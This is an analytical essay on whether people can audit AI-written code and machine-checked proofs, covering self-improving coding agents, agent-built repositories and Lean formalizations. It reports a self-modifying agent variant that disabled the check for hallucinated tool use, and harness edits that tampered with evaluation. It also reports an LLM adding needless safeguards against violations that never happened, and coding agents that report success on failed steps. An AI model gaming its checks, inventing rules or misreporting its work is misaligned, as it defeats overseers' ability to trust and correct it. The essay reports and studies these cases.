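The "insert" action does the same as "replace", so it deletes the text it was supposed to add to. The command also changes every occurrence at once, so an agent changing 42 to 100 would turn 142 into 1100 as well. The feature's tests cover replacement in this mode but not insertion. A reader can find both faults in a few minutes, whereas a benchmark score would show at most that something in the new version was not working well.

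So each edit is legible on its own, but it is harder to say how much each contributed. The comparisons in the table change the search but not the individual features, and the path to the best SWE-bench agent includes two versions that scored worse than their parents. Zhang and colleagues can list the features the final agent has that the first lacked, but the list doesn't show how much of the 30-point gain came from each. They also warn that repeated self-modification could produce increasingly complex logic that people can't interpret, though their system did not reach that point in 80 rounds.

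### A variant that switched off its check

In a separate experiment, the same researchers used the DGM to reduce hallucinations in which the model behaves as if it had used a tool when it had not. One variant scored highly by defeating the check that detected this behaviour. The researchers found the edit responsible using the archive, which records the agent each version came from and what changed.

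The DGM's edit resembles the Eurisko rule that added its name to other rules' discoveries. Both raised a number that the system rewarded, but neither did the work that the number was meant to measure. Lenat's team had to watch the rule run to understand it, while the DGM researchers used the archive to find the specific change in the code.

A record like this helps only if somebody reads it. Zhou and colleagues describe an audit of several self-improving systems, which found harness edits that tampered with the evaluation. Some of these edits persisted in the ancestry of the agent the search finally selected as best. A change to how a task ends or what gets logged can look like routine maintenance. Zhou and colleagues argue that the parts of a system that propose or judge an edit should not be able to weaken the checks that approve it, which is close to what Lenat's team decided. The DGM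 keeps its archive and its rule for choosing parents outside the code agents can edit.

### Editing the procedure that makes the edits

The DGM's diagnosis step also lies outside that code. It turns failure logs into a proposal by following instructions that people wrote and that stay the same in every round. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that this limits the system to tasks that resemble programming. Getting better at repairing software probably also makes an agent better at editing itself, but getting better at writing poetry does not.

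A hyperagent is a single Python program with two parts. The *task agent* does the work, such as reviewing a research paper, and the *meta agent* edits the program, including its own code. At first, the task agent makes one call to a model, and the meta agent receives the location of the code and past results, with an instruction to change anything. The model, the tests and the rule for choosing parents stay fixed in the main experiments.

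The system matched the DGM's gains on Polyglot and did better than earlier self-improving systems at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. Some of the most useful edits gave the meta agent a lasting memory and a way to track performance across versions. The researchers then moved hyperagents from those two tasks to a new one, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The hyperagents still produced good task agents, and nearly all the benefit came from the transferred meta agent. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish that improvement speeds itself up or continues without limit.

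When a system can edit its meta agent, a reader has to follow the meta agent's history as well as that of the rest of the code. The DGM's diagnosis step is fixed, so a reader who understands it knows how every proposal in the archive came about. With a hyperagent, the thirtieth version may owe its form to a procedure that the twentieth version introduced and the twenty-fifth replaced. To find out why a feature is there, a reader has to go back to the meta agent that was in use when the system added it. Features such as a performance log may make this easier because they leave notes that people can read, but the system can change those notes.

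### Learning from another branch

In the DGM, an edit typically responds to one agent's failure on one task, and it can be hard to tell a real weakness from bad luck. The Mendel Gödel Machine (MGM) keeps this kind of edit and adds two others (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). One compares the same agent's attempts at two different tasks to find a weakness that shows up in both. The other compares attempts at the same task by two agents from different branches of the archive. If only one agent solved it, the system prompts the other to work out what the successful agent did differently and build that into its own code.

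With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, the MGM raised the Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.2% after 24 edits. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), which scores an agent partly by how well its descendants do, reached 77.9% from the same starting agent with the same number of edits and tests. The final MGM agent solved 210 of the 225 tasks in the full benchmark. Without comparisons between branches, the MGM reached only 74.6%.

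In one case, a habit passed from one branch of agents to another without any code being copied. Two agents, numbers 1 and 2, failed an exercise about chess queens. A descendant of agent 2 solved it after learning to match the exact function names, values and error messages that the tests required. Agent 8, from that branch, later served as the model for an edit to a failing agent elsewhere in the archive, and the resulting agent 15 solved the exercise too. A reader who follows agent 15's ancestry therefore finds no precursor to the habit, and has to know that the edit was modeled on agent 8 to explain it.

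Most of the MGM's changes concerned this same habit of reading the tests and interfaces, extracting exactly what they require, and checking the result against them before finishing. That is a clearer account of the gains than the DGM's list of features. However, Liu and colleagues based it on descriptions of what each edit was supposed to implement. As with the descriptions in EvoMaestro, the tool for following an evolutionary search, the code may do something else. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that good evidence does not guarantee a correct, general or maintainable edit.

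### Harnesses that only grow

Agents that rewrite their own code mostly add to it. Zhou and colleagues describe how a harness can fill up when each local fix becomes another prompt rule, memory entry or tool wrapper, while the part that caused the problem stays in place. This makes the harness larger, more entangled and harder to audit. Unlike the introns of genetic programming, these additions run and may affect behaviour, so no algebraic rule can identify the useless ones.

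Some changes that agents make to their own code address problems that never existed. In a study called *Phantom Guardrails*, which Zhou and colleagues summarise, an LLM proposed changes to a harness after seeing harmless input that resembled a violation of a familiar rule. In 15 of 60 runs it added a safeguard against the violation, and the safeguard stayed because the system could add parts but not remove them. The LLM never did this when the input resembled nothing in particular. An auditor who found such a safeguard would reasonably assume that something had once gone wrong.

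The survey also suggests that some of the edits a system keeps may do little to improve it. In one system, ten rounds of edits improved the score. When the researchers removed parts one at a time, they found that the gains that carried over to other settings came from the tools, the long-term memory and the code connecting them to the model. The other edited parts contributed little. Another study compared evolved harnesses with simpler methods that used the same budget to search for solutions to each task. The evolved harnesses did not consistently do better.

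### Choosing changes by reading them

If the text of an edit is informative, a system might decide which edits to keep by reading them instead of scoring the resulting agents. In November 2026, Ren, Rong and colleagues tested this with a system called ELITE (*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*).

In each round, an LLM reads the current agent's code and proposes seven improvements, each aimed at a specific limitation. The agent implements each one separately, starting from the same version, so the changes can be compared side by side. Simple scripts reject any version that does not compile or that alters files it should leave alone. The LLM then looks for changes that work well together, and for ones that are redundant, conflicting, incomplete or needlessly complex. It rewrites a compatible selection as one new version. If that version passes stricter checks, it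 replaces the current agent. The system never runs the new agents on benchmark tasks.

The researchers compared ELITE with the DGM and the HGM, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model in all three. The success rates of the three systems are averages over three runs, while the task attempts and hours for the DGM and the HGM come from one run each:

| | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Task attempts during search | Hours |
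|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | | |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 810 | 43.2 |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 800 | 15.7 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 0 | 4.9 |

The DGM and the HGM chose their agents using the same 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks in the first column, so they had an advantage there. On the other two benchmarks, which none of the systems used during the search, only ELITE improved noticeably on the starting agent. With a different model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE fell further behind the DGM on SWE-bench Pro (45.6% versus 50.0%) but again did best on the other two.

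This is good evidence that a reader, or at least an LLM, can tell much about how useful an edit is from its code. But it does not show that reading an edit can replace running it, because the LLM did not reliably catch changes that stopped the agent from working. Without the scripts that reject broken versions, ELITE's average over the three benchmarks fell to 52.0%, well below the starting agent's 62.7%. Even with the scripts, two of the five updates that ELITE accepted in one run made the agent worse. In the first successful round of that run, all seven separate versions passed the checks, but one solved only 3.3% of the tasks, while the other six solved between 76.7% and 83.3%.

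The researchers also read the edits from this run themselves, and found that the main idea of 25 of the 41 proposals that passed the checks had made it into a combined version. They could often say exactly what an edit did and confirm it with a small experiment. For example, one edit let the agent see whether a command had failed, and another let it read very long output without hanging. The researchers tested each edit, and the version that combined them, on a command that fails silently and one that prints 100,000 lines. Each edit handled only one of the commands, while the combined version handled both.

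Another case, from a run with Qwen-3.7-Plus, shows the kind of fault that careful reading can catch. To replace a line in a file, an agent has to quote the line exactly, and a stray space can make the command fail. One proposed change avoided such failures by accepting the most similar text it could find. When asked to replace `timeout_s`, which was not in the file, it replaced `timeout_ms`, a different setting. The combined version tolerated only differences in spaces at the end of a line. The looser rule might well have raised a benchmark score by rescuing many failed commands, but on rare occasions it would have silently changed the wrong text.

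Ren and colleagues avoid crediting any single edit with a gain in score. They can establish what harness code does because it is ordinary code, but how much it helps depends on how the model uses it.

### A readable harness around an opaque model

In every system described here except Eurisko, the search edits the harness and leaves the LLM alone. Here is a simplified version of one of the DGM's improvements:

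```python
attempts = [model(task) for i in range(3)]
best = model("Which of these is best?", attempts)
```

The code shows that the agent makes three attempts and that the model chooses one, but not what the attempts will contain or why the model will choose that one. Both depend on billions of numerical weights, which a reader can't understand from the two lines of code.

The DGM's results show how much this matters. The researchers took the best harnesses from their two searches and ran them, unchanged, with other models:

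| Harness evolved on | Model | Starting harness | Evolved harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (used to score agents in the search) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

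Zhang and colleagues take these figures as a sign that the improvements carry over to other models, and for the first harness they clearly do. But the same text added 10 points with one model and 40 with another, and the second harness added little more than a point with either Claude model. Nobody could have predicted these differences by reading the harness.

The problem is greater when an edit is an instruction in English. Much of what the MGM learned amounts to telling the model to read the tests closely and check its work. Anyone can understand that advice, but the model may not follow it. The quality of the edits also depends on the model. When Liu and colleagues replaced Qwen3.6 with a larger model specialised in coding, the MGM gained 8.4 points on SWE-bench Verified instead of 10, from a much lower starting score. They suspect that the coding model was worse at working out why an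 agent had failed, a step that happens almost entirely inside the model.

An auditor can still learn some important things from a harness's code, such as which tools the model has, whether a command stops after two minutes, whether the agent runs the tests before it hands over its work, and whether a person has to approve a change. These limits hold whatever the model outputs, as long as the agent can't edit them. If the agent modifies its own code, an auditor needs to check that condition in every version.

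Edits to a harness are also easier to undo than changes to a model. Zhou and colleagues point out that people can often trace a harmful harness edit and withdraw it, while restoring an earlier copy of a model removes everything it has learned since. They examined 14 commercial and community products and found none documented as retraining its model on a user's own code, though three could make lasting changes to the harness. The DGM's creators suggest that future versions might rewrite their own training scripts and so update the model. The archive would still show every change to the script, but the main effect of each change would be a new set of weights.

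## Human readers and machine readers of AI-written code

A programmer could read, in a day, every edit that led to the best DGM agents. Agents that build a whole product write far more code, and other agents do much of the reading. Code that is easy for those agents to read won't necessarily be easy for people.

### A million lines that nobody typed

In late August 2025, three engineers at OpenAI started with an empty repository and a rule that no person would write any of its code. Ryan Lopopolo of OpenAI described the result in a February 2026 post, *Harness Engineering*. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote the product, its tests, its documentation and the team's internal tools. After five months, the repository had about a million lines, hundreds of people at OpenAI had used the product, and the team had grown to seven. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken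 about ten times as long.

An engineer describes a task, and the agent writes the code and opens a pull request. It reviews its own change, asks other agents to review it, and keeps revising until all the agents approve. The team merged about 1,500 pull requests in the five months. People may review them but don't have to, and the team has handed almost all reviewing to agents.

Codex copies the patterns it finds in a repository, including bad ones. At first the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". (SWE-Maintain found that untidy code did little harm over three changes, but this team had made hundreds.) The clean-up took too long, so the engineers wrote a set of "golden principles", such as using a shared function instead of writing a similar one. Agents now regularly search the code for violations and propose fixes. Automatic checks also enforce naming rules,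 file size limits, and a fixed set of layers, with rules for which layers can use which.

Lopopolo says the repository is "optimized first for Codex's legibility". The team accepts code that people would have written differently, as long as it is correct, maintainable and legible to later agents.

Much of what helps Codex also helps a person. The team first tried one long instruction file, but it crowded out the task and soon went out of date. They replaced it with a guide of about 100 lines that points to design documents, plans and records of decisions. An agent can't use a decision that exists only in a chat thread or in someone's memory, so the team records those decisions in the repository. An outside auditor needs them written down for the same reason, and many human-run projects keep no such record.

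The auditor no longer has colleagues who know the code because they wrote it. Oertel and colleagues found that people miss far more errors in unfamiliar code than in their own. Nobody on the OpenAI team wrote any of the code, so they may know much of it no better than an outsider does. The team also had Codex write its own versions of some functions that public libraries provide. This puts the full source of those functions in the repository, but a programmer who already knew the library has to read the replacement.

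Birgitta Böckeler, in a memo also titled *Harness Engineering*, notes that all these measures concern the internal quality of the code. She would have liked an account of how the team verifies what the product does, and she notes that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code. The post describes agents that operate the product and record videos of a fault before and after the repair. But it gives no defect counts, and nobody tested whether a person could follow the code. Lopopolo also acknowledges the team doesn't yet know how well the structure will hold up over years.

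### How much a person can read

A million lines in 1,500 pull requests is an average of 667 lines each. Lopopolo reports that the team produced 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, or about 2,300 lines. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, found that programmers who checked their own code at 200 lines an hour or less caught more than half of its defects. At 200 lines an hour, each OpenAI engineer would have to read for nearly 12 hours a day, and at twice that speed for almost six. An auditor who arrived at the end and read at 200 lines an hour would need 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work, to read everything once.

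The estimate is rough. Some of the million lines are documentation, which is quicker to read than code. But the total leaves out lines that agents wrote and later replaced, which a reviewer of every change would also have had to read. Lopopolo writes that people can review most of the clean-up changes in under a minute. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer can read about three lines in a minute, so unless these changes are tiny, the reviewer is mostly trusting the rule behind them.

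Other teams have hit the same limit. An engineer in Google Cloud's Office of the CTO describes a pull request so large that no single reviewer could grasp it, and reports that the bottleneck had moved from writing software to reviewing and integrating it. Amplifying, which tracks coding agents on public GitHub projects, found no human reviewer for 54.5% of the merged agent pull requests in its sample of larger projects. The sample has only 268 pull requests, and Amplifying's index is still a preview.

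Large companies still report a lot of human involvement. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that human developers review the AI-generated code. In October 2026, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI is automating some parts of AI research but humans remain involved.

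The 88% figure shows that people take part in most changes, but not that they read the code. Someone can steer an agent by giving it instructions and looking at the finished product. OpenAI's engineers also steered the work in their experiment and may have read very little of the code.

Human review is more practical when an agent does a lot of work but proposes few changes. *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes an 11-hour unattended search for ways to speed up one of Google's programming tools. Engineers then reviewed the proposals, accepting two and rejecting four.

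### Experiments on reading machine-written changes

Long before LLMs, a tool called GenProg used genetic programming to repair bugs, building patches from code already in the program. In *A Human Study of Patch Maintainability*, Fry, Landau and Weimer (2012) tested how well people could follow the patched code. They used 32 real defects from six C programs, with 40 patches written by developers or by GenProg. Each participant read 23 extracts of 50 lines and answered a question about each, such as what value a variable has on a given line. Most of the 157 participants were recruited online, and the researchers kept the 102 who met a minimum standard of accuracy.

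Some of GenProg's patches came with a comment that another program had generated by analysing the code, in a form like "when calling A, if X, do Y instead of Z". Compared with the original faulty code, people took 10.6% less time to answer questions correctly about these patches, and 20.9% more time for human-written patches that the projects had kept. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the types of patch.

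The generated comments may explain the advantage of the GenProg patches that had them. Fry and colleagues describe GenProg's patches without comments as slightly less maintainable than human ones. The human patches came with their developers' own notes but never with a generated comment, so the study can't show how one would have affected their maintainability.

One of the defects shows how poorly these questions measure whether a repair is correct. A PHP function compared too few characters of two strings. The developer deleted the three lines that cut the comparison short. GenProg changed a different function, one that trims strings, so that it subtracts 1 from the length and then enters a loop that does nothing. Both patches passed the test for the bug and 8,471 others. But GenProg's changed lines, as the paper prints them, shorten every string by one character, even when there is nothing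 to trim, which looks like a new bug. People still answered questions about GenProg's version, with its generated comment, 6.05% more accurately than questions about the original code, while their answers about the developer's version were 0.25% less accurate than those about the original.

The participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. Their confidence in an answer correlated only weakly (0.18) with whether it was right. When asked what makes code maintainable, they most often mentioned descriptive variable names, but such names did not predict correct answers. The questions asked participants to follow code, not judge it, so this result doesn't mean that names are useless.

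Reading a suggested repair can also take as much effort as writing one. *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches* reports an experiment in which all the developers knew which line was faulty, and one group was given five machine-made patches for it, one of them correct. That group produced no more correct repairs than the others and saved no time. A patch's style also affects whether people will accept it. *Automatic patch generation learned from human-written patches* (2013), It Will Never Work in Theory's summary of work by Kim and colleagues, reports that 89 students and 164 developers found patches based on human repairs more acceptable than GenProg's.

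LLMs write much more conventional code than GenProg did. In the trial by Borg and colleagues, 75 people extended a stranger's code without AI help. The median time was 136 minutes if the stranger had used an AI assistant and 173 if not. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower with the AI-assisted code, and the trial had only about a 17% chance of detecting a small effect. A large slowdown is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

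In the same trial, the median developer with an assistant added 123 lines for the first feature, compared with 166 for the median developer without one. But four of the 39 people with assistants added more than 2,000 lines each. One added 10,788, about nine-tenths of which were comments, tests and a styling library. This suggests that the assistants did not generally make programs longer, but made it easy for a few people to produce far more than a colleague would want to read.

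### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

The maintainers of a software project decide whether a change is good enough to keep. The evaluation group METR asked four maintainers from three well-known Python projects to review 296 changes by five AI models. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now more than a year old. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

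The maintainers also reviewed 47 human changes that had already been merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% counts as 50%. After this adjustment, the models' average acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below their average score on the automatic tests, and roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

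Some rejections were about style, but in others the tests had missed that the change did not solve the problem or broke other code. An agent that received the maintainers' comments could probably have fixed many of these faults, but METR gave each agent only one attempt. METR's *Research update towards reconciling slowdown with time horizons* (2025) looked at a smaller set of 15 changes and estimated that those that passed the human-written tests still needed an average of 26 minutes of repair. The original maintainers had taken an average of 1.3 hours to do the tasks themselves.

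The 68% approval rate also matters for audits. These human changes averaged about 17 lines and had already satisfied one set of maintainers, yet another expert rejected almost a third. Many of the rejected changes needed only a little more work, so the experts may have disagreed more about standards than about what the code did. Even so, the disagreement makes one expert's approval weaker evidence than it sounds.

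### Understanding code that an assistant wrote for you

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether engineers who request code understand it even if they don't write it. They gave 52 engineers, most of them junior, up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with Trio, an unfamiliar Python library for running several operations at once. Half had an assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on debugging, reading code and the ideas behind the library.

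According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the engineers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, while those without it averaged 67%. The gap was largest on the debugging questions. The engineers with the assistant finished about two minutes faster on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The researchers watched the screen recordings and grouped people by how they had used the assistant:

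| Use of the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated the code, then asked about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Delegated all the coding | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a few questions, then delegated | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |

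The groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the more capable engineers may have asked more questions. The overall difference of 17 points is better evidence because the researchers assigned the assistant at random. The participants were learning an unfamiliar library, and an expert might lose less. But an engineer who signs off on an agent's code is often dealing with unfamiliar code too, and debugging is the skill she would need most.

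### Will code drift away from human notation?

Line breaks, indentation and comments help people read code, but they add tokens that someone pays for when a model reads it. *The Hidden Cost of Readability* (2025) reports that removing the formatting from code in four languages cut input tokens by an average of 24.5%, with little effect on how well models could complete the code.

The pneumonia function from the first section could be shortened to one line:

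```python
def a(p):return p["age"]//10-3*p["asthma"]>=5
```

If the records store asthma as true or false, this code makes the same decisions as the original in 45 characters instead of 126. A formatting tool can restore the line breaks and spaces instantly, so a company could store compact code for its models and show people a tidy copy. But the tool can't recover the names `admit` and `score`, because the short version doesn't contain them. An LLM could suggest replacements, but they might be wrong, as some of LILO's were.

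*AI Coders Are Among Us* (2024) proposes SimPy, a version of Python with a grammar designed for models. SimPy reduced the number of tokens by 10.4% for GPT-4. A converter can translate it to and from ordinary Python, so a person could still read a program stored in SimPy as long as the converter was correct.

The main force toward code that people can read is that models learned to program from code people wrote for each other. Lopopolo reports that Codex works better with technologies that programmers call "boring", partly because they are common in its training data. Böckeler likewise observes that what is good for humans keeps turning out to be good for AI, and suggests that teams may settle on fewer programming tools as a result. In the LILO experiments, the LLM solved fewer tasks when it had to use functions with names like `fn_42`. A new notation would have to save enough tokens to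 make up for similar losses in performance.

This protection could weaken as agents write more of the code that later models learn from, because those models may pick up habits that never had to suit a human reader. A company could also train a model on a private notation. For now, a saving of 10% or even 25% seems a modest reason to abandon a notation that both people and models know. The volume of code is a more immediate problem for human readers, who can't keep up even when every line is in ordinary Python.

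### Explanations in place of reading

People who don't have time to read the code can ask a model to explain it. The comments in the study by Fry and colleagues suggest that this can work, but a program wrote them by following a fixed procedure. It worked out how a patch changed conditions and values, then put the result into a template. It described what the patch did but didn't try to explain why.

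An LLM can also explain why the code was written as it was. An auditor will often want this more than a description of what the code does, but the code may not contain enough information to confirm it. Even the LLM's description of what the code does can be wrong, as LILO's sometimes was, and coding agents often report success on steps they have failed. Shen and Tamkin use the term "overreliance" for human decisions that follow a model's errors.

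How an explanation is written affects how easily a reader can check it. A model might say that the pneumonia function "admits older patients, with an adjustment for asthma." This is accurate but doesn't reveal that asthma makes admission less likely. The model could instead say that the function "admits a 75-year-old without asthma and turns away a 75-year-old with asthma." A programmer can confirm this by running the function twice, and a doctor can object to it without knowing Python.

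An explanation can restore some understanding by directing the reader to something in the code that she can test. If she accepts it without testing it, she is trusting the explainer much as she would otherwise have trusted the programmer. The two engineers who scored 86% in the Trio trial had the code in front of them when they questioned the assistant, and had to answer the quiz without its help.

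In a large program, the reader can check only a sample of the explanations. If she picks 60 functions at random and finds that all 60 explanations are correct, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the explanations are wrong. In a repository with 5,000 functions, almost 250 explanations could still be wrong, including the one for the function that decides whom to admit.

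## Proofs and tests in place of reading

A proof can cover every case, while a reader who samples explanations can miss the one that matters. *Complexity and Explainable AI* (2023), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, recounts an exchange between the theorists Lance Fortnow and Ryan Williams. Fortnow imagined a fast algorithm for a large class of hard problems. People could use it to find the smallest circuit for planning a salesman's route, but they would have no idea why the circuit worked, much like a first-time reader of Massalin's sign function. Williams replied that the same algorithm could find the shortest proof that the circuit did what they wanted. They might not understand the proof either, but software could check it.

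Nobody has Fortnow's algorithm, but AI systems now write formal proofs too long for anyone to read, so we can see how well Williams's reply works in practice.

### What is left to read

In a proof assistant such as Lean, someone writes a statement in a formal language, and a person or an AI system writes a proof of it. A small program called the kernel checks every step. If the kernel works correctly, people can skip the proof, but they still have to read the statement. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, looks roughly like this:

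```lean
theorem fermat (a b c n : ℕ) (ha : a > 0) (hb : b > 0) (hc : c > 0)
    (hn : n > 2) : a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The symbol ℕ stands for the whole numbers from 0 up. The brackets hold the assumptions, and the conclusion follows the last colon.

If the writer forgot the assumption that *a* is above 0, the statement would be false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and the kernel would reject every attempted proof. But if the writer typed `n < 0` instead of `n > 2`, the theorem would be trivially true, because no whole number is below 0 and there would be no cases to prove. The kernel would then accept a one-line proof. Checking proofs can therefore expose a statement that is too strong to be true, but not one that is weaker than the writer intended.

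For a program, the statement to be proved is that it meets its specification. A sorting program should return a list that is in order and contains the same items as the input. If the specification requires only that the list be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

Machine-checked proofs appeal to mathematicians because none of them can personally verify every result their work relies on, a problem that the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck". On Lean's leaderboard for AI provers, reviewers examine each proposed problem carefully, and a tool checks the solutions automatically.

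People also need to check what a proof assumes. Lean can work out the value of an expression from its logical definition, or more quickly by running compiled code. The security company Trail of Bits found that the two methods disagreed about an operation that extracts part of a text (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). For a position far beyond the end of the text, the definition gave an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Together the two results imply that an empty text is not empty. Anything follows from a contradiction, and the company used this one to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

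The fault was outside the kernel, and Lean's developers fixed it within five days. A careful reader could also have spotted a warning sign with Lean's command for listing a proof's axioms, because the list included an extra axiom that amounts to trusting the compiler.

### Fermat's Last Theorem and the enormous theorem

Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 129 pages long. Two months into the review of his first version, a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took him a year to repair. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof in 11 days in August 2026. The Lean proof follows a simplified version of Wiles's argument and has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, the main community library it builds on.

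Reading the proof once would take about 32 years of full-time work at the 200 lines an hour that Kemerer and Paulk recommended for code review. According to a companion document, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote only the one-line statement of the goal. A tool confirmed that this statement matches the one in Mathlib, and the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Someone who trusts the checkers therefore has to read only the statement, the few definitions behind it and the list of axioms.

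The agents also wrote 29,511 intermediate theorems. Nobody has to read those statements to trust the result, because bad wording affects only whether a theorem helps to prove the next one. The agents still checked one another's statements before starting on the proofs, and caught several false ones that they would otherwise have tried to prove.

The classification of finite simple groups is a harder case. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and the simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days. The agents produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean, which would take more than a century to read.

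The statement of the classification of finite simple groups is itself hard to read. It has to define three kinds of infinite family, one of which has sixteen varieties, and 26 exceptional groups outside these families. The largest exception, the Monster, has about 8 × 10<sup>53</sup> elements, so it has to be defined indirectly, and probably only a specialist could confirm that the definition is right. If one of these definitions were loose enough to admit every finite simple group, the theorem would be trivial and the kernel would still accept its proof.

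The project also found mistakes that readers had missed. Axiom lists 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record, besides many typographical and similar errors. The most substantial concerns the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important step in the classification. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) reports a flaw in a published argument for the theorem, which the formalization avoided by taking another route. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) says that the theorem is true even though the proof was wrong. Mathematicians had relied on the classification for decades, so the machine was better than generations of expert readers at checking that each step follows from the last.

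### How far a machine's proof can shrink

Provers trained by reinforcement learning are often rewarded for a correct proof whatever its length, and their proofs resemble the bloated programs that genetic programming produces. One system's Lean proof of a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad has 4,357 lines, 16 times the length of its informal version. In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small language model to shorten such proofs.

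Their system first deletes steps that do nothing, the equivalent of introns. The model then proposes many shorter versions, Lean rejects those that fail, and the process starts again from the shortest survivor. The table gives average lengths in tokens, which here are the words and symbols of Lean code:

| Problems | Original proofs | Without idle steps | After shortening | Average cut per proof |
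|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F (mostly school competitions) | 334 | 302 | 75 | 87.9% |
| PutnamBench (university competition) | 1,468 | 1,359 | 811 | 57.2% |

Idle steps made up less than a tenth of the length. Most of the savings came from finding a different proof, and in one case the system replaced 1,097 tokens with 76. Longer proofs were harder to shorten, although they need it most. Four long Olympiad proofs were cut by an average of 49%, a reduction that would still leave more than 2,000 lines of a 4,357-line proof.

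The team also tried having a second model repair the shortened proofs that Lean had rejected. It often succeeded, but the repaired proofs tended to be longer than the originals, and fewer than 5% beat the best version the system already had.

Shortening a proof is much safer than pruning an evolved program. Pruning can change what the program does in cases missing from the training data, whereas a shorter proof that passes the kernel establishes exactly the same statement as the long one, so nothing a user relies on has changed. It is less certain that the shorter proof is easier to understand. Gu and colleagues measured length, checking speed and usefulness for training other models, but not human understanding, and a short proof can depend on one powerful automatic step that hides the idea.

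### Proofs that people have understood

AI systems can also produce mathematics that people can follow. In December 2026 Anthropic published a paper by Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem. In *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, Antipov (2026) contrasts the paper's five pages with a century of research.

The problem concerns operators, which are rules that move every point of a space in a linear way. A subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a point out of it. In a finite number of dimensions, every operator on a complex space keeps at least one line in place, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras explains in *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026). Claude built an operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, where lengths and angles behave much as in ordinary geometry, that has no closed invariant subspace except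 the zero point and the whole space. ("Closed" means that the subspace contains the limits of its own sequences.)

The Lean version has 3,753 lines. An outside group rebuilt it and ran three separate checkers, and Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) also reports how the group examined the statement. It had two main worries:

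- Mathematicians had found such operators in the 1980s on Banach spaces, a broader class that need not have angles. A theorem about those would have been correct and old.
- Without the word "closed", the claim would be false. Take any nonzero point, apply the operator again and again, and collect all finite sums of multiples of the results. The operator never leaves this collection, which is too small to fill the space.

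The group confirmed that the statement concerns Hilbert spaces and that the proof fails without the requirement that subspaces be closed. This part of the audit consisted of carefully reading a few definitions. Anthropic's researchers had read the paper and improved its presentation, and the mathematician Cătălin Badea published a step-by-step explanation of the construction within days.

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture had a similar reception in November. It concerns polynomials whose inputs are 0s and 1s and whose value stays between 0 and 1, and it holds that some input must have a substantial influence on the value, however many inputs there are. One consequence is that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. Physical Superintelligence's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*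 (2026) reports that the company's system had a proof on the third day and that Lean accepted it.

Four experts then worked through the proof. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026), written with help from Anthropic's public models, presents it in four main steps. This version accepts weaker numerical bounds than the original to make the ideas clearer, so understanding it is not quite the same as understanding the theorem that Lean checked.

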